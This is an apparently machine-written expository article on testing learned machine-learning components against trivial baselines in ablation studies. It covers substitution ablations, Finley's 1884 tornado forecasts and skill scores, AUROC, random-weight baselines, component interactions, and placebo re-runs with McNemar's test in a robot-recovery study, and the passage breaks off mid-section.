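# Testing learned components against trivial baselines in machine learning research

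## What an ablation measures and why removal is not enough

A learned component is a part of a machine learning system whose behaviour comes from training. Examples are a gate that controls which information a model passes on, a probe that reads some property from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output), a monitor that raises an alarm, and a reward model that scores answers. When adding such a component improves a system, researchers tend to attribute the improvement to what the component has learned. They usually check this with an ablation study, in which they change one component, leave the rest of the system alone, and measure how performance changes.

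The term "ablation" comes by analogy from biology and surgery, where it means removing tissue. Allen Newell brought it into artificial intelligence in a tutorial on speech recognition published in 1975. Building the components of a speech recognition system one by one does not tell engineers how much each contributes to the whole.

A removal ablation takes a component out and measures how much worse the system does. A substitution ablation replaces the component with an untrained or simpler part and leaves everything else unchanged. The substitute can be a trivial baseline, such as a constant, a random choice or a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. It can also be a simple baseline, which is a small model trained on plain inputs, such as a linear model on word counts. A simple baseline is usually harder to beat because it has also learned something. Removal shows whether the component helps,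 but not whether an untrained or simpler part would help as much. Substitution tests this, so it is needed to judge whether the component's learning matters.

### What removal leaves open

Removing a component changes several things at once. A model without its gate has fewer parameters, does less computation per example, and loses any noise the gate injected during training. Noise can help by itself, as in dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training so that a network does not rely on particular combinations of them. Removing a gate could therefore make the system worse even if the gate had learned nothing useful.

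Better tuning may also explain a gain credited to a new component. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained that researchers too often proposed many changes together without proper ablations, so readers could not tell which change had produced the gain. They cited work on language modelling by Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom, who found that a series of published improvements credited to new architectures came from better hyperparameter tuning (the choice of settings, such as the learning rate, that training itself does not adjust). When compared on equal terms, the LSTM, a network design hardly modified since 1997, performed best. A removal ablation will miss this problem if the experimenter tunes the full system carefully, deletes the part and keeps the old settings. Lipton and Steinhardt also wrote that ablation is neither necessary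 nor sufficient for understanding a method, and is sometimes impractical to run.

Reviewers have since come to routinely ask for ablations. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) found that nearly half of the submissions from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, received at least one review that mentioned ablations. They also collected 230 ablations from 83 conference papers and classed 41% as removals and 59% as modifications. Modifications include any change to a component, such as a different layer size or a random replacement, so the 59% does not show that most authors test what their components have learned.

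The damage from removing a component is also hard to interpret. Some systems collapse without a part, which shows little more than that something has to be there. In a neural network, "removing" a component usually means setting its output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the subnetworks that researchers identify inside language models, notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. The later layers adapted to the component's usual outputs, which may be nothing like zero. Removal therefore already substitutes something for the component, in this case an unplanned constant, and some researchers prefer to use the component's average output for that reason.

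Part of the loss can also come from general disruption. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compares removing chosen layers with removing the same number of random layers, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that mixes attention layers with linear ones, mean perplexity was about 66 times higher after removing random layers than after removing the attention layers. That factor is unreliable because some of the random draws included critical early layers. Still, without the random removals, readers could not have known that the loss from removing attention was small for the number of layers removed.

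Deleting part of a model's activations may not remove the information it carries. A common procedure with probes is to find the direction in the activations that the probe reads, delete it, and see whether the model's accuracy on its task falls. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a fresh probe after the deletion, and it recovered the original probe accuracy in every case because the model also held the same quantity in other directions. The size of the drop in task accuracy, whether near zero or large, therefore does not show whether the model needs the information. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly until a linear probe could no longer find the quantity, and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same dimension. Representations that had looked irrelevant turned out to account for most of the model's task performance. The comparison with random subspaces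 thus favoured the learned representation, although the method erases only what a linear probe can read.

### Splitting the gain in two

With three systems in hand (component removed, substitute in place, learned component in place) the total gain splits into two parts:

total gain = learned − removed = (substitute − removed) + (learned − substitute)

Comparing a system that has a trivial substitute in place of the learned component with one that has nothing there shows what the system gains from having anything at all in that position, while the further gain from using the learned component instead of the substitute comes from the component's training.

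Suppose a classifier answers 70.0% of test questions correctly without a gate, 73.8% with a gate whose weights are random, and 74.0% with the learned gate. A removal ablation would measure a gain of 4.0 points, but the random gate provides 3.8 of them. The ablation therefore does not show that the model has learned what to let through. Learning accounts for only 0.2 points, or two questions on a test set of 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

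The formula is an identity that holds for any substitute, so the share it assigns to learning depends on the substitute. If the researcher had tried only a constant gate, and that gate had scored 70.5%, the formula would have assigned 3.5 points to learning. Any unfairness in the comparison also affects the result. If the learned gate got fifty rounds of tuning and the random gate got one, the 0.2 points include any effect of the extra tuning.

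Medicine uses the same design when it gives one group of patients a pill without the active ingredient. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) applies it to small code models that try to repair their own faulty programs in response to errors. One of its preregistered comparisons, with success criteria fixed beforehand, tested a learned controller against a placebo without the learned content. The placebo did better by a net two units, so the experiment gave no support to the claim that the content was responsible for any benefit. Because the study had little statistical power, the result does not show that the content was useless, much less that the placebo helped.

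Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, ran the comparison on real gates in a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with only 31 million parameters. The gate scored which positions in a text the model should attend to at each step. When Aquino-Michaels trained gate and model together, perplexity averaged 48.73 with learned gates and 49.83 with random gates that never changed, over three runs each. The model without a gate reached 37.32. Such a gate is meant to make attention sparse, so some loss of quality was to be expected. The random gates raised perplexity by 12.51 points, and learning the gates reduced that increase by 1.10 points, or about 9%.

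Freezing the trained model and training only the gate gave a very different result, with a perplexity of 37.29 for the learned gate and 46.86 for the random one. Removing the gate would have shown almost no effect (37.29 against 37.32), while substituting a random gate shows a gap of 9.57. Neither comparison is enough by itself, because a gate that had learned to let everything through would also score about 37.3, and a random gate is easy to beat when random gating does harm. A stricter test, which let the gate keep only 64 of 512 positions, gives better evidence for the learned gate. Its perplexity was 48.83, close to the 46.00 of an oracle that always keeps the positions with the most attention. Across the sparsity levels tested, gates trained this way closed more than 94% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. The study is a small preprint by a single author, but it illustrates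 how a component can deserve credit in one training arrangement and very little in another.

The timing of the swap also matters. If the random gate is there from the start of training, the rest of the model can adapt to it, so the experiment tests whether the system needed a learned gate at all. A swap after training measures how much the finished model depends on its learned gate. The two results can differ, because a finished model may depend heavily on a component that it could have learned to do without during training.

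### Finley's tornado forecasts

The decomposition takes the score for granted, and a badly chosen score can make a useless substitute look better than a skilled system. The standard example comes from weather forecasting. In July 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental programme that had issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States from March to May of that year. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into one table:

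| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged his forecasts by the percentage that proved correct, which was 96.6% (28 hits and 2,680 correct negatives out of 2,803). Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. That August, a letter writer in *Science* who signed only as "G." wrote that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%.

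The constant forecast is correct more often because the base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs, is low. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, a base rate of 1.8%, so "no" is nearly always right. Never forecasting a tornado loses Finley's 28 hits but avoids his 72 false alarms, which gives 44 more correct forecasts.

Yet Finley's forecasts clearly had skill. Ebert and Milne (2022) point out in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that 28 of his 100 warnings coincided with a tornado, more than 15 times the 1.8 or so expected if he had issued them at random. Accuracy hides this skill because it counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm (72 divided by 28), Finley's forecasts are better overall than always forecasting no tornado, and few people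 at risk from tornadoes would set the ratio lower.

In November 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that does reflect Finley's knowledge. It assumes a forecaster who is infallible on a fraction *i* of occasions and guesses on the rest, saying "tornado" with some fixed probability *r* whatever the weather. The hit rate, the share of tornadoes that he forecasts, is then *i* + (1 − *i*)*r*. The false-alarm rate, the share of tornado-free occasions on which he warns anyway, is (1 − *i*)*r*. Peirce's score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which equals *i*. Finley's hit rate was 28/51, or 54.9%, and his false-alarm rate was 72/2,752, or 2.6%, so his score is 0.523. The constant forecaster scores zero because both its rates are zero, so Finley now ranks above it on the same 2,803 forecasts, reversing the result under the earlier metric.

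### Skill scores, AUROC and the base rate

Forecasters generalised the idea of discounting what a trivial baseline would achieve anyway into the skill score:

skill = (score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse. The baseline can be chance, but EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a training page for meteorologists, notes that chance is relatively easy to beat and mentions persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and climatology (the long-run average) as alternatives.

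The choice of baseline can decide whether a forecaster appears to have skill. If the score is accuracy and the baseline is "always no", Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. If the baseline instead issues 100 warnings at random, it would be right about 2,656 times, and his skill is +0.36. This is the Heidke skill score, and *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the same 36%. Gilbert's correction for chance, which ignores the easy correct negatives, gives 0.216. Ebert and Milne argue that only Peirce's score is suitable for rare and severe events, partly because a measure should not reward people for never predicting them. For an ablation, the practical rule is to try more than one trivial baseline and report the comparison with the best of them.

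The invented gate's skill score is (74.0 − 73.8)/(100 − 73.8), or 0.8% of the possible improvement over the random gate. Measured against the system with no gate, the score would be 13%.

Finley's forecasts were yes or no, but most probes and monitors output a number, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it, AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1. A constant output gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and a random output gets 0.5 on average. For a detector with only two outputs,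 AUROC equals one half plus half of Peirce's score, so Finley's forecasts get 0.76.

Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the base rate. If there were ten times as many tornado-free days of the same kind, Finley's AUROC would still be 0.76, while the accuracy of "always no" would rise towards 100%. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing a learned component with a trivial baseline, which is known in advance to score 0.5.

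Because AUROC does not depend on how common an event is, it does not show what share of a detector's warnings will be correct. Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado warnings came true. If tornadoes had struck on half of all occasions, and his hit rate and false-alarm rate had stayed the same, about 95% of his warnings would have come true, but the AUROC would have been identical. Test sets for monitors often contain equal numbers of good and bad cases, but real traffic seldom does, so a monitor with a high AUROC on such a set can still produce mostly false alarms in use.

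## Choosing what to put in the component's place

Each substitute tests a different explanation of the gain. Suppose a company answers questions with two models, a cheap one that gets 60% right and an expensive one that gets 80% right, and a trained router assigns each question to one of them. The router might do better than the cheap model alone because it identifies hard questions, because it follows a crude rule such as sending every long question to the expensive model, or simply because the expensive model answers some of the questions. The substitutes below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, but there are exceptions, such as the constant forecast that beat Finley's on accuracy.

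### From constants to small trained models

A constant baseline replaces the component's output with the same value for every input. The rest of the system is unchanged and still receives the right kind of signal, but the signal carries no information about the input. If the learned component clearly outperforms the constant, its gain does not come from a uniform shift in the system's behavior.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillRep* that such a shift accounted for more than half of one gain. Their system searches a library of 111,247 "skills" for the one that fits a request. Each skill is a document that explains to an AI agent how to do some type of task. In a module called document-side expansion, a language model writes sample requests for each skill, and the system moves the skill's embedding (the list of numbers that represents its text) towards them. This raised the search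 score, MRR@10, by 3.10 points. MRR@10 is 100 if the right document always comes first, 50 if it always comes second, and 0 if it never reaches the top ten. Mixing the average of all the sample requests into every skill's embedding raised the score by 1.67 points, so only the other 1.43 points depended on what the language model had written for each skill.

Replacing a component's output with its average can be just as unusual for the rest of the system as replacing it with zero. For example, a gate that is nearly always 0 or 1 may average 0.5, but fixing it at 0.5 halves every signal, which the learned gate hardly ever does. The resulting damage makes the learned gate look better than it is.

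A random baseline acts as often as the component does but ignores the input. For the router, this means choosing questions at random to send to the expensive model, while keeping that model's share of questions the same. If the component beats this baseline, neither how often it acts nor the noise it adds explains the benefit. However, a component that does nothing can also beat this baseline if random outputs do harm, as the random gates in sparse attention did.

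Shuffling gives each input the output that the component produced for some other input. The outputs keep their exact values and frequencies and lose only their link to the inputs. For a yes-or-no router, this is almost the same as the weighted coin. For a component that outputs scores or vectors, shuffling matches the real outputs more closely than a random generator, which would rarely reproduce their distribution. A component that beats its own shuffled outputs must be fitting them to the input. However, the size of the gap depends on which inputs swap outputs. If all the questions are about algebra, a swapped output may still suit its new question, so the test understates what the component learned. The test can also overstate it when texts differ greatly in length, because a swapped output may then make no sense at all.

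A component with frozen random weights has the same architecture as the learned one and still responds to its input, but its weights stay at the random values they had before training. Unlike a coin flip, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If the learned component beats it, then training, and not only the architecture, produced the gain. Researchers have applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, by freezing some of their parts, and to the training signal, by assigning random rewards.

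When a learned component ties with frozen random weights, it is worth checking whether the component learned anything. Aquino-Michaels trained a gate with a hard cut-off that kept only the 64 top-scoring positions. The learned gate reached a perplexity of 71.22, and the random gate reached 71.24. The "learned" gate could not have learned anything, because the cut-off passed no training signal back to it.

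A hand-written rule uses the input sensibly without fitting any parameters, for example by sending every question of more than 50 words to the expensive model. A component that beats the rule has learned more than the obvious regularity. In text search the standard rule is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the request, adjusted for the document's length. On the SRA-Bench benchmark, Sun and colleagues measured 54.88 for BM25 and 43.02 for the trained encoder (the network that turns text into embeddings) of an earlier system, SkillRouter. On a different test set the same encoder scored 80.84 and BM25 scored 64.42, so testing on either set alone would have been misleading.

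Rules can involve learning too. Someone who picks the 50-word limit by trying several limits on the test questions has fitted a parameter. BM25 came out of years of research on search, so a trained component that only ties with it may have learned a great deal. The tie shows only that the job did not need training.

The last substitute is a small model trained only on surface features, which are properties of a text that can be measured without understanding it, such as length, format and single words. The small model gets the same labelled examples and test set as the component. If the component scores higher, it must be using something beyond these features. Probes can also be checked with a control task, which trains the probe on random labels to measure how much it can memorise.

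If a component ties with a surface-feature model, it may rely on the same cues, or it may have learned something deeper that doesn't raise its score because longer questions in the test set happen to be harder. Testing both on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source than the training data, can distinguish these cases if length and difficulty aren't correlated there.

### Why random weights keep useful information

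Frozen random weights preserve much of the structure of their input, so a tie with them does not prove that a component does nothing. Let *x* and *y* be two inputs with many coordinates, and let *R* be a matrix with *k* rows whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*k*. Multiplying an input by *R* replaces its coordinates with *k* random mixtures of them. The squared distance between *Rx* and *Ry* equals, on average, the squared distance between *x* and *y*, with a typical relative error of √(2/*k*). With 200 random mixtures, the error is about 10%, however many coordinates the inputs had.

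The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to all pairs in a set of points, and the number of mixtures it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. The mixtures therefore keep nearby inputs close and distant inputs apart, which preserves most of what a classifier needs. The tutorial *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021) treats a whole network with random weights as a stack of such projections, with a nonlinear step after each.

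Random features sometimes work much better than the raw input, and preserving distances does not explain why. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) found a reason in image recognition. They studied networks that slide a small filter across an image, square its response at every position and add up the squares. They proved that if the filter wraps around at the image's edges, the image that produces the largest sum is a simple wave at the filter's strongest frequency.

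The proof works because sliding a filter over an image multiplies each frequency in the image by the strength of that frequency in the filter. Squaring then widens the differences, so the unit responds most to an image made up of a single wave at the filter's strongest frequency. The position of the wave makes no difference, because the unit adds up its responses over all positions. A random filter also has a strongest frequency, so it already detects a certain kind of texture anywhere in the image, which is useful for recognising objects.

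Saxe and colleagues then compared random with trained filters in 11 architectures, training a linear classifier on top of the random filters. On a grayscale version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best network with trained filters classified 59.5% of images correctly, and the best with random filters 53.2%. A linear classifier on the raw pixels reached 28.2%. Random filters therefore achieved 25.0 of the 31.3 points that trained filters gained over raw pixels. Training the filters improved every architecture, but many networks with trained filters did worse than networks with random filters and better-chosen filter and pooling sizes.

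A tie with frozen random weights thus shows that training added little to what the architecture provided. The component may still be essential, as in the CIFAR-10 system, where replacing the random filters with raw pixels would have lowered the score by 25 points. Saxe and colleagues suggested that researchers routinely report results with random weights, so that readers can tell a good learning algorithm from a good architecture.

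One of their comparisons also shows how hard it is to make such a test fair. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, a network with random filters reached 95.2% accuracy, close to the 96.1% of a trained network of similar design. But the random network had 48 filter maps and the trained one had 16, so the extra maps may have made up for some of the missing training.

### Matching the substitute to the component

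A substitute should differ from the learned component only in what the component has learned. In the router example, suppose the cheap model answers 60% of questions correctly and the expensive model 80%. The trained router sends half of the questions to the expensive model, and the system scores 71%. A random router that also sends half of them there would score 70%, so the trained router's choice of questions adds one point. A random router that sends only 10% there would score 62%. Comparing the trained router with that one would show a nine-point gain, but eight of those points come from using the expensive model five times as often.

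A component with an adjustable threshold should be compared with its baseline at the same operating point. *PERSIST* (2026) describes a system that uses three trained gates to help find the boundaries between shots in a video. Removing a gate can change how readily the system reports a boundary, which would affect the number of false alarms at a fixed threshold. The study therefore compared all versions at thresholds where they found the same share of real boundaries. On natural footage, the versions with gates missing still produced more false alarms than the full system in all three training runs.

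If a component adds a vector to a model's activations, the substitute vector should have the same length (norm), because a longer vector has a larger effect whatever its direction. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) tests a method that adds a vector to the internal state of puzzle-solving networks, in a direction computed from their own readout. The control added vectors of the same length in random directions, following the same rule for when to apply them. The computed direction beat the average of three random ones by 8.33 and 11.13 percentage points on two Sudoku solvers and by 4.07 on a maze solver. The uncertainty intervals all excluded zero, so the length of the vector does not explain the gain.

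A baseline can match a component in one quantity but not in another. Another SkillRep module, background projection, deletes from each document's embedding a few directions that the documents in the library share. It added 1.63 points, while Sun and colleagues found that deleting two or four random directions changed the score by 0.01 at most. This rules out the idea that having fewer dimensions helps by itself. But an embedding has 1,024 dimensions, so two random directions hold on average only about 0.2% of its squared length, and deleting them could hardly have helped or harmed anything. Directions chosen because the documents share them hold more, so the random deletion matched background projection in the number of directions but not in how much it removed.

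Parameters and computation need matching too. Aquino-Michaels fine-tuned one attention layer of the language model Qwen3-1.7B together with either a learned gate or a frozen random one, for 5,000 steps with identical settings. Both versions ended at a perplexity of 8.80, against 8.70 with no gate. Even with equal steps, the outcome depends on how much of the model can train. In another experiment, with gates on every layer, perplexity was 10.71 with learned gates and 42.26 with random ones when nothing but the learned gates could train. When eight of the 28 layers could train as well, perplexity was 10.48 and 17.40, which reduced the learned gates' advantage from 31.55 points to 6.92. A frozen gate has as many parameters as a learned one but none that training can change, so some of the remaining advantage may simply reflect the learned gates' extra capacity to fit the data.

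Some methods include a control that uses equal compute in their normal operation. *Prune to Probe* (2026) briefly switches off selected neurons in a reasoning model and measures how the decision to stop reasoning changes, then does the same with random neurons. If switching off random neurons changes the decision substantially, the model is sensitive to disturbance in general, so the method rejects the case even when the selected neurons have a much larger effect. This is stricter than looking only at the difference between the component and its substitute.

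Papers seldom report how many settings the researchers tried, so tuning is easy to overlook. Sun and colleagues chose SkillRep's settings on the same requests they used to test it. To estimate how much this had helped, they split the requests in half, tried 3,150 combinations of settings on one half, and ran the best one on the other. It scored 0.60 points below the best combination for that second half. This difference is too small to explain SkillRep's lead of seven to nine points over the strongest competing systems, but it is about as large as the 0.63 points that background projection adds to the otherwise complete system.

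Random substitutes also need enough draws. With only three, a component no better than random would still beat all of them one time in four. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* used five draws of random layers for its perplexity comparison, so a few unlucky draws could dominate the average. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) used 5,000 to test whether individual neurons in a small network specialise more than chance would predict. Each draw randomised the directions of parts of the neurons' weight vectors but kept their lengths. None of the 5,000 matched the trained network's share of specialised neurons. This is strong evidence that training produced the specialisation, but not that the specialisation makes the network more accurate.

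### Learned reasoning vectors against random ones

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) ran several of these controls on one system, and its learned parts passed them. The researchers wanted to know what a "thinking" model, trained to reason at length before it answers, has learned that its base model lacks. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text with occasional help.

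At each step the hybrid compares the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the two models would choose. If they agree, it writes that token. If they disagree, a small sparse autoencoder trained on the thinking model's activations assigns the moment to one of 5 to 15 categories, such as "problem decomposition" or "performing calculations". The hybrid then adds a vector learned for that category to the base model's activations, and a small network sets the strength of the push. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

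gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model reached 69.5% accuracy, the hybrid 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap between the other two. On the harder MATH500 it recovered about 60%, which makes the average 77%. A pair of models with 1.5 billion parameters gave almost exactly the same average.

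Venhoff and colleagues replaced the learned vectors with random ones of the same length but kept the categories and the strength network. Recovery fell to −28% in one model pair and −13% in the other, which shows that the directions of the learned vectors matter. A negative value means that the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

These figures exaggerate how much the learned directions contribute, though. Subtracting −28% from 77% would attribute 105% of the gap to them, more than the whole system recovers, because the random vectors made performance worse. The strength network had been trained with the learned vectors, so the strengths it applied were not suited to random ones. The researchers had also picked the learned vectors as the best of three trained sets, using separate problems. A stricter control would retrain the strength network around fixed random vectors and choose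 the best of several sets. In another control, Venhoff and colleagues randomised both the vectors and the categories, leaving only the strength network intact. Recovery was −8% and −1%, so the strengths alone contribute nothing.

Random categories make a harder test because the component still uses its learned vectors and only the choice among them is random. Recovery was then 20% to 28%, so pushing with a randomly chosen learned vector at the right moment achieves roughly a quarter to a third of the full effect, and the rest requires the right category. Choosing categories at random is similar to shuffling the component's outputs, but shuffling would also keep the frequency of each category. That could matter because a single category accounted for 37% of the larger model's pushes on MATH500.

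The researchers also pushed at random positions in the text instead of those where the two models disagreed. Recovery fell to −8% in the smaller model but only to 28% in the larger one. The disagreements are found by running the thinking model alongside the base model, so some of the hybrid's success comes from the thinking model's guidance on when to push. This fits the study's conclusion that such training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

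The controls cover two of the nine model pairs, and in both the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning (rewards for its own answers). In pairs where the thinking model was trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, even the full system recovered only about 11% of the gap on average.

### When components overlap

A component's measured value also depends on what else is in the system. For two components A and B, let *f* be the system's score with the listed parts present. The gain from adding A alone is *f*(A) − *f*(neither), and the gain from adding it last is *f*(A and B) − *f*(B). The second minus the first is the interaction:

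interaction = *f*(A and B) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) + *f*(neither)

A negative interaction means that the components overlap, and a positive one means that they help each other. If two components do exactly the same job, removing either one doesn't change performance, so a removal ablation would make both look useless.

Sun and colleagues measured both gains for four SkillRep modules, once on an encoder that they had fine-tuned for matching requests to skills and once on the original encoder. Besides document-side expansion and background projection, the modules were query-side expansion, in which a language model describes a skill that would suit the request, and a lexical channel, which adds BM25 scores. The gains are in MRR@10 points:

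| Module | Original, alone | Original, last | Fine-tuned, alone | Fine-tuned, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-side expansion | 1.40 | 4.38 | 6.28 | 5.74 |
| Document-side expansion | 4.80 | 2.88 | 3.10 | 1.07 |
| Background projection | 5.55 | 4.82 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| Lexical channel | 4.81 | 6.03 | 4.32 | 4.25 |

On the fine-tuned encoder, document-side expansion adds 3.10 points when used alone and 1.07 when added after the other three modules. The four modules' separate gains sum to 15.33 points, but together they add only 13.15. On the original encoder, the modules reinforce each other slightly, with separate gains that sum to 16.56 and a joint gain of 17.30. Used alone, query-side expansion helps the least of the four on the original encoder and the most on the fine-tuned one, so someone who tested it only on the original encoder might have dropped it.

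The gains from query-side and document-side expansion overlap because both methods reduce the same error. After fine-tuning, the embeddings of all requests share a direction that only marks them as requests, and this shared part raises the scores of wrong documents more than those of right ones. Query-side expansion shrinks this shared part in the request, while document-side expansion evens out its effect across the documents. When query-side expansion is already in use, document-side expansion has less to correct, and its gain falls from 3.10 to 2.10.

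This also suggested a better substitute for document-side expansion than the constant. Deleting the shared direction from the documents, without mixing any sample requests into them, added 2.96 points on the fine-tuned encoder. That leaves 0.14 points for the skill-specific text, compared with 1.43 when the constant was the substitute. Sun and colleagues still used the sample requests to find the direction, but nearly all of the gain came from a single correction applied to the whole library.

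Query-side expansion did much better in a similar test. Sun and colleagues deleted the words in its generated descriptions that appeared in the right document but not in the request, and its gain fell by 3.12 points. Deleting the same number of other words, matched for rarity, reduced the gain by only 0.08. The test requires knowing the right document in advance, so it is a diagnostic, not a usable search method. It shows that much of the gain depends on particular words the language model supplied, and extra text of the same kind would not have done as well.

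## Deciding whether a difference is real: pairing, re-runs and equivalence tests

Replacing a learned component with a trivial baseline will nearly always change the system's score slightly, and the difference may come from chance. A near-tie is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the two versions perform alike or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) faced both problems in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, which tested a trained component that helps a robot recover from failure. They measured how often outcomes change by chance and published enough figures for readers to check the main calculations.

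### A trained corrector against a script

The robot runs on π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Its weights are frozen, so it does not learn while in use. When it fails, the arm often slows down, hovers or repeats a movement. Sheng and colleagues added a system that detects this, takes over the arm for 40 time steps and then hands control back.

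A stall monitor, which is a hand-written rule, raises an alarm if the arm has nearly stopped moving after a time limit. A trained corrector then moves the arm. It is a small neural network with 75,828 parameters that takes only the robot's 14 joint angles as input and outputs the next 20 positions, twice per alarm. To get training examples, the researchers had a planning program with access to the exact state of the scene attempt rescues in simulation. They replayed each rescue to check that the policy usually failed without it, and trained the corrector on the 116 rescues that passed.

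The rival system has no neural network. At the time limit, whether or not the arm has stalled, a script moves the joints steadily back to the angles they had 120 steps earlier. This also takes 40 steps, after which the policy resumes. The time limit is 1.2 times the step by which three-quarters of the successful practice runs had finished, with a minimum of 100.

Sheng and colleagues used four simulated tasks from the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. For each task they took 324 starting scenes, each generated from its own random seed, and ran every scene three times with the corrector and three times without. This gave 972 pairs of episodes per task and 3,888 in all.

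| Task | Success without help | Change with corrector, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | +13.5 [9.4, 17.7] |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 [−2.9, 4.2] |
| Place an object on the left | 38.3% | +2.3 [−1.0, 5.6] |
| Place an object on the right | 34.0% | −0.8 [−4.3, 2.5] |

The corrector clearly helped on the hammer task and had no detectable effect on the other three. A removal ablation would have shown a 13.5-point gain from the corrector on the hammer task. But the timer and script gained 15.3 points there, and the script gained 14.9 when the stall monitor triggered it. On the first 324 pairs, pausing the arm or making a fixed movement changed success by less than two points, so interrupting the policy was not enough. The arm apparently had to move somewhere useful, and returning to its own earlier position was sufficient.

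### Placebo re-runs

On the hammer task, the policy succeeded with the corrector in 63.5% of the episodes it had failed alone. Some of these episodes might have succeeded on a second try without the corrector, because the policy picks its actions partly at random. Sheng and colleagues therefore ran the unchanged policy again on the same scenes. This placebo re-run succeeded in 43.2% of the episodes that had failed the first time, so about two-thirds of the apparent rescues would probably have happened without the corrector.

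Luck also works in the other direction. The re-run failed in 36.8% of the episodes that had succeeded the first time, while with the corrector the figure was 29.1%. These are breakage rates, and a study that reports only rescues leaves them out. If *b* is the policy's success rate without help, the net effect is

net = rescue rate × (1 − *b*) − breakage rate × *b*

With *b* = 0.54, the corrector's net effect is 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 = 0.292 − 0.157 = 0.135, which matches the 13.5 points in the table. The placebo's net effect is 0.432 × 0.46 − 0.368 × 0.54 = 0.199 − 0.199 = 0. It has to be zero because the placebo compares a system with itself. Subtracting it therefore doesn't change the size of the gain, but only shows where the gain came from. About 9.4 of the 13.5 points came from rescues beyond the placebo rate, and the other 4.1 came from breaking fewer successes than a plain re-run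 does.

On the QR code task, the corrector rescued 40.7% of failed episodes, but the placebo rescued 43.3%, so the corrector's rate alone doesn't show that it was useful.

The re-run also suggests another simple baseline. A robot that could recognise a failed episode, reset the scene and try once more would gain about 19.9 points (0.432 × 0.46) on the hammer task, more than either the corrector or the script gained. Sheng and colleagues did not test this because their system cannot recognise final failure or put objects back.

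All of the randomness in these outcomes came from the policy. When the researchers also fixed the policy's random numbers, three repeats of 100 hammer scenes gave identical outcomes. They left the randomness in for the main experiment because a deployed policy has it too, and because any intervention changes everything that follows.

Researchers can also run a placebo on other systems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples of answers from the same language model. A physical robot has no seed to reuse, so the experimenter has to rebuild the scene. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), evaluators put the objects back in place by laying a saved image of each starting scene over the camera view. They did not know which of the two policies was running.

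### Paired tests and repeated scenes

The percentages for the hammer task imply the following counts:

| | Success with corrector | Failure with corrector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without corrector | 372 | 153 | 525 |
| Failure without corrector | 284 | 163 | 447 |
| Total | 656 | 316 | 972 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the discordant pairs, in which one run succeeded and the other failed. If the corrector made no difference, each of the 437 discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

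z = (284 − 153) / √(284 + 153) = 6.3

Chance alone would produce a value beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time, so 6.3 is very strong evidence of a gain.

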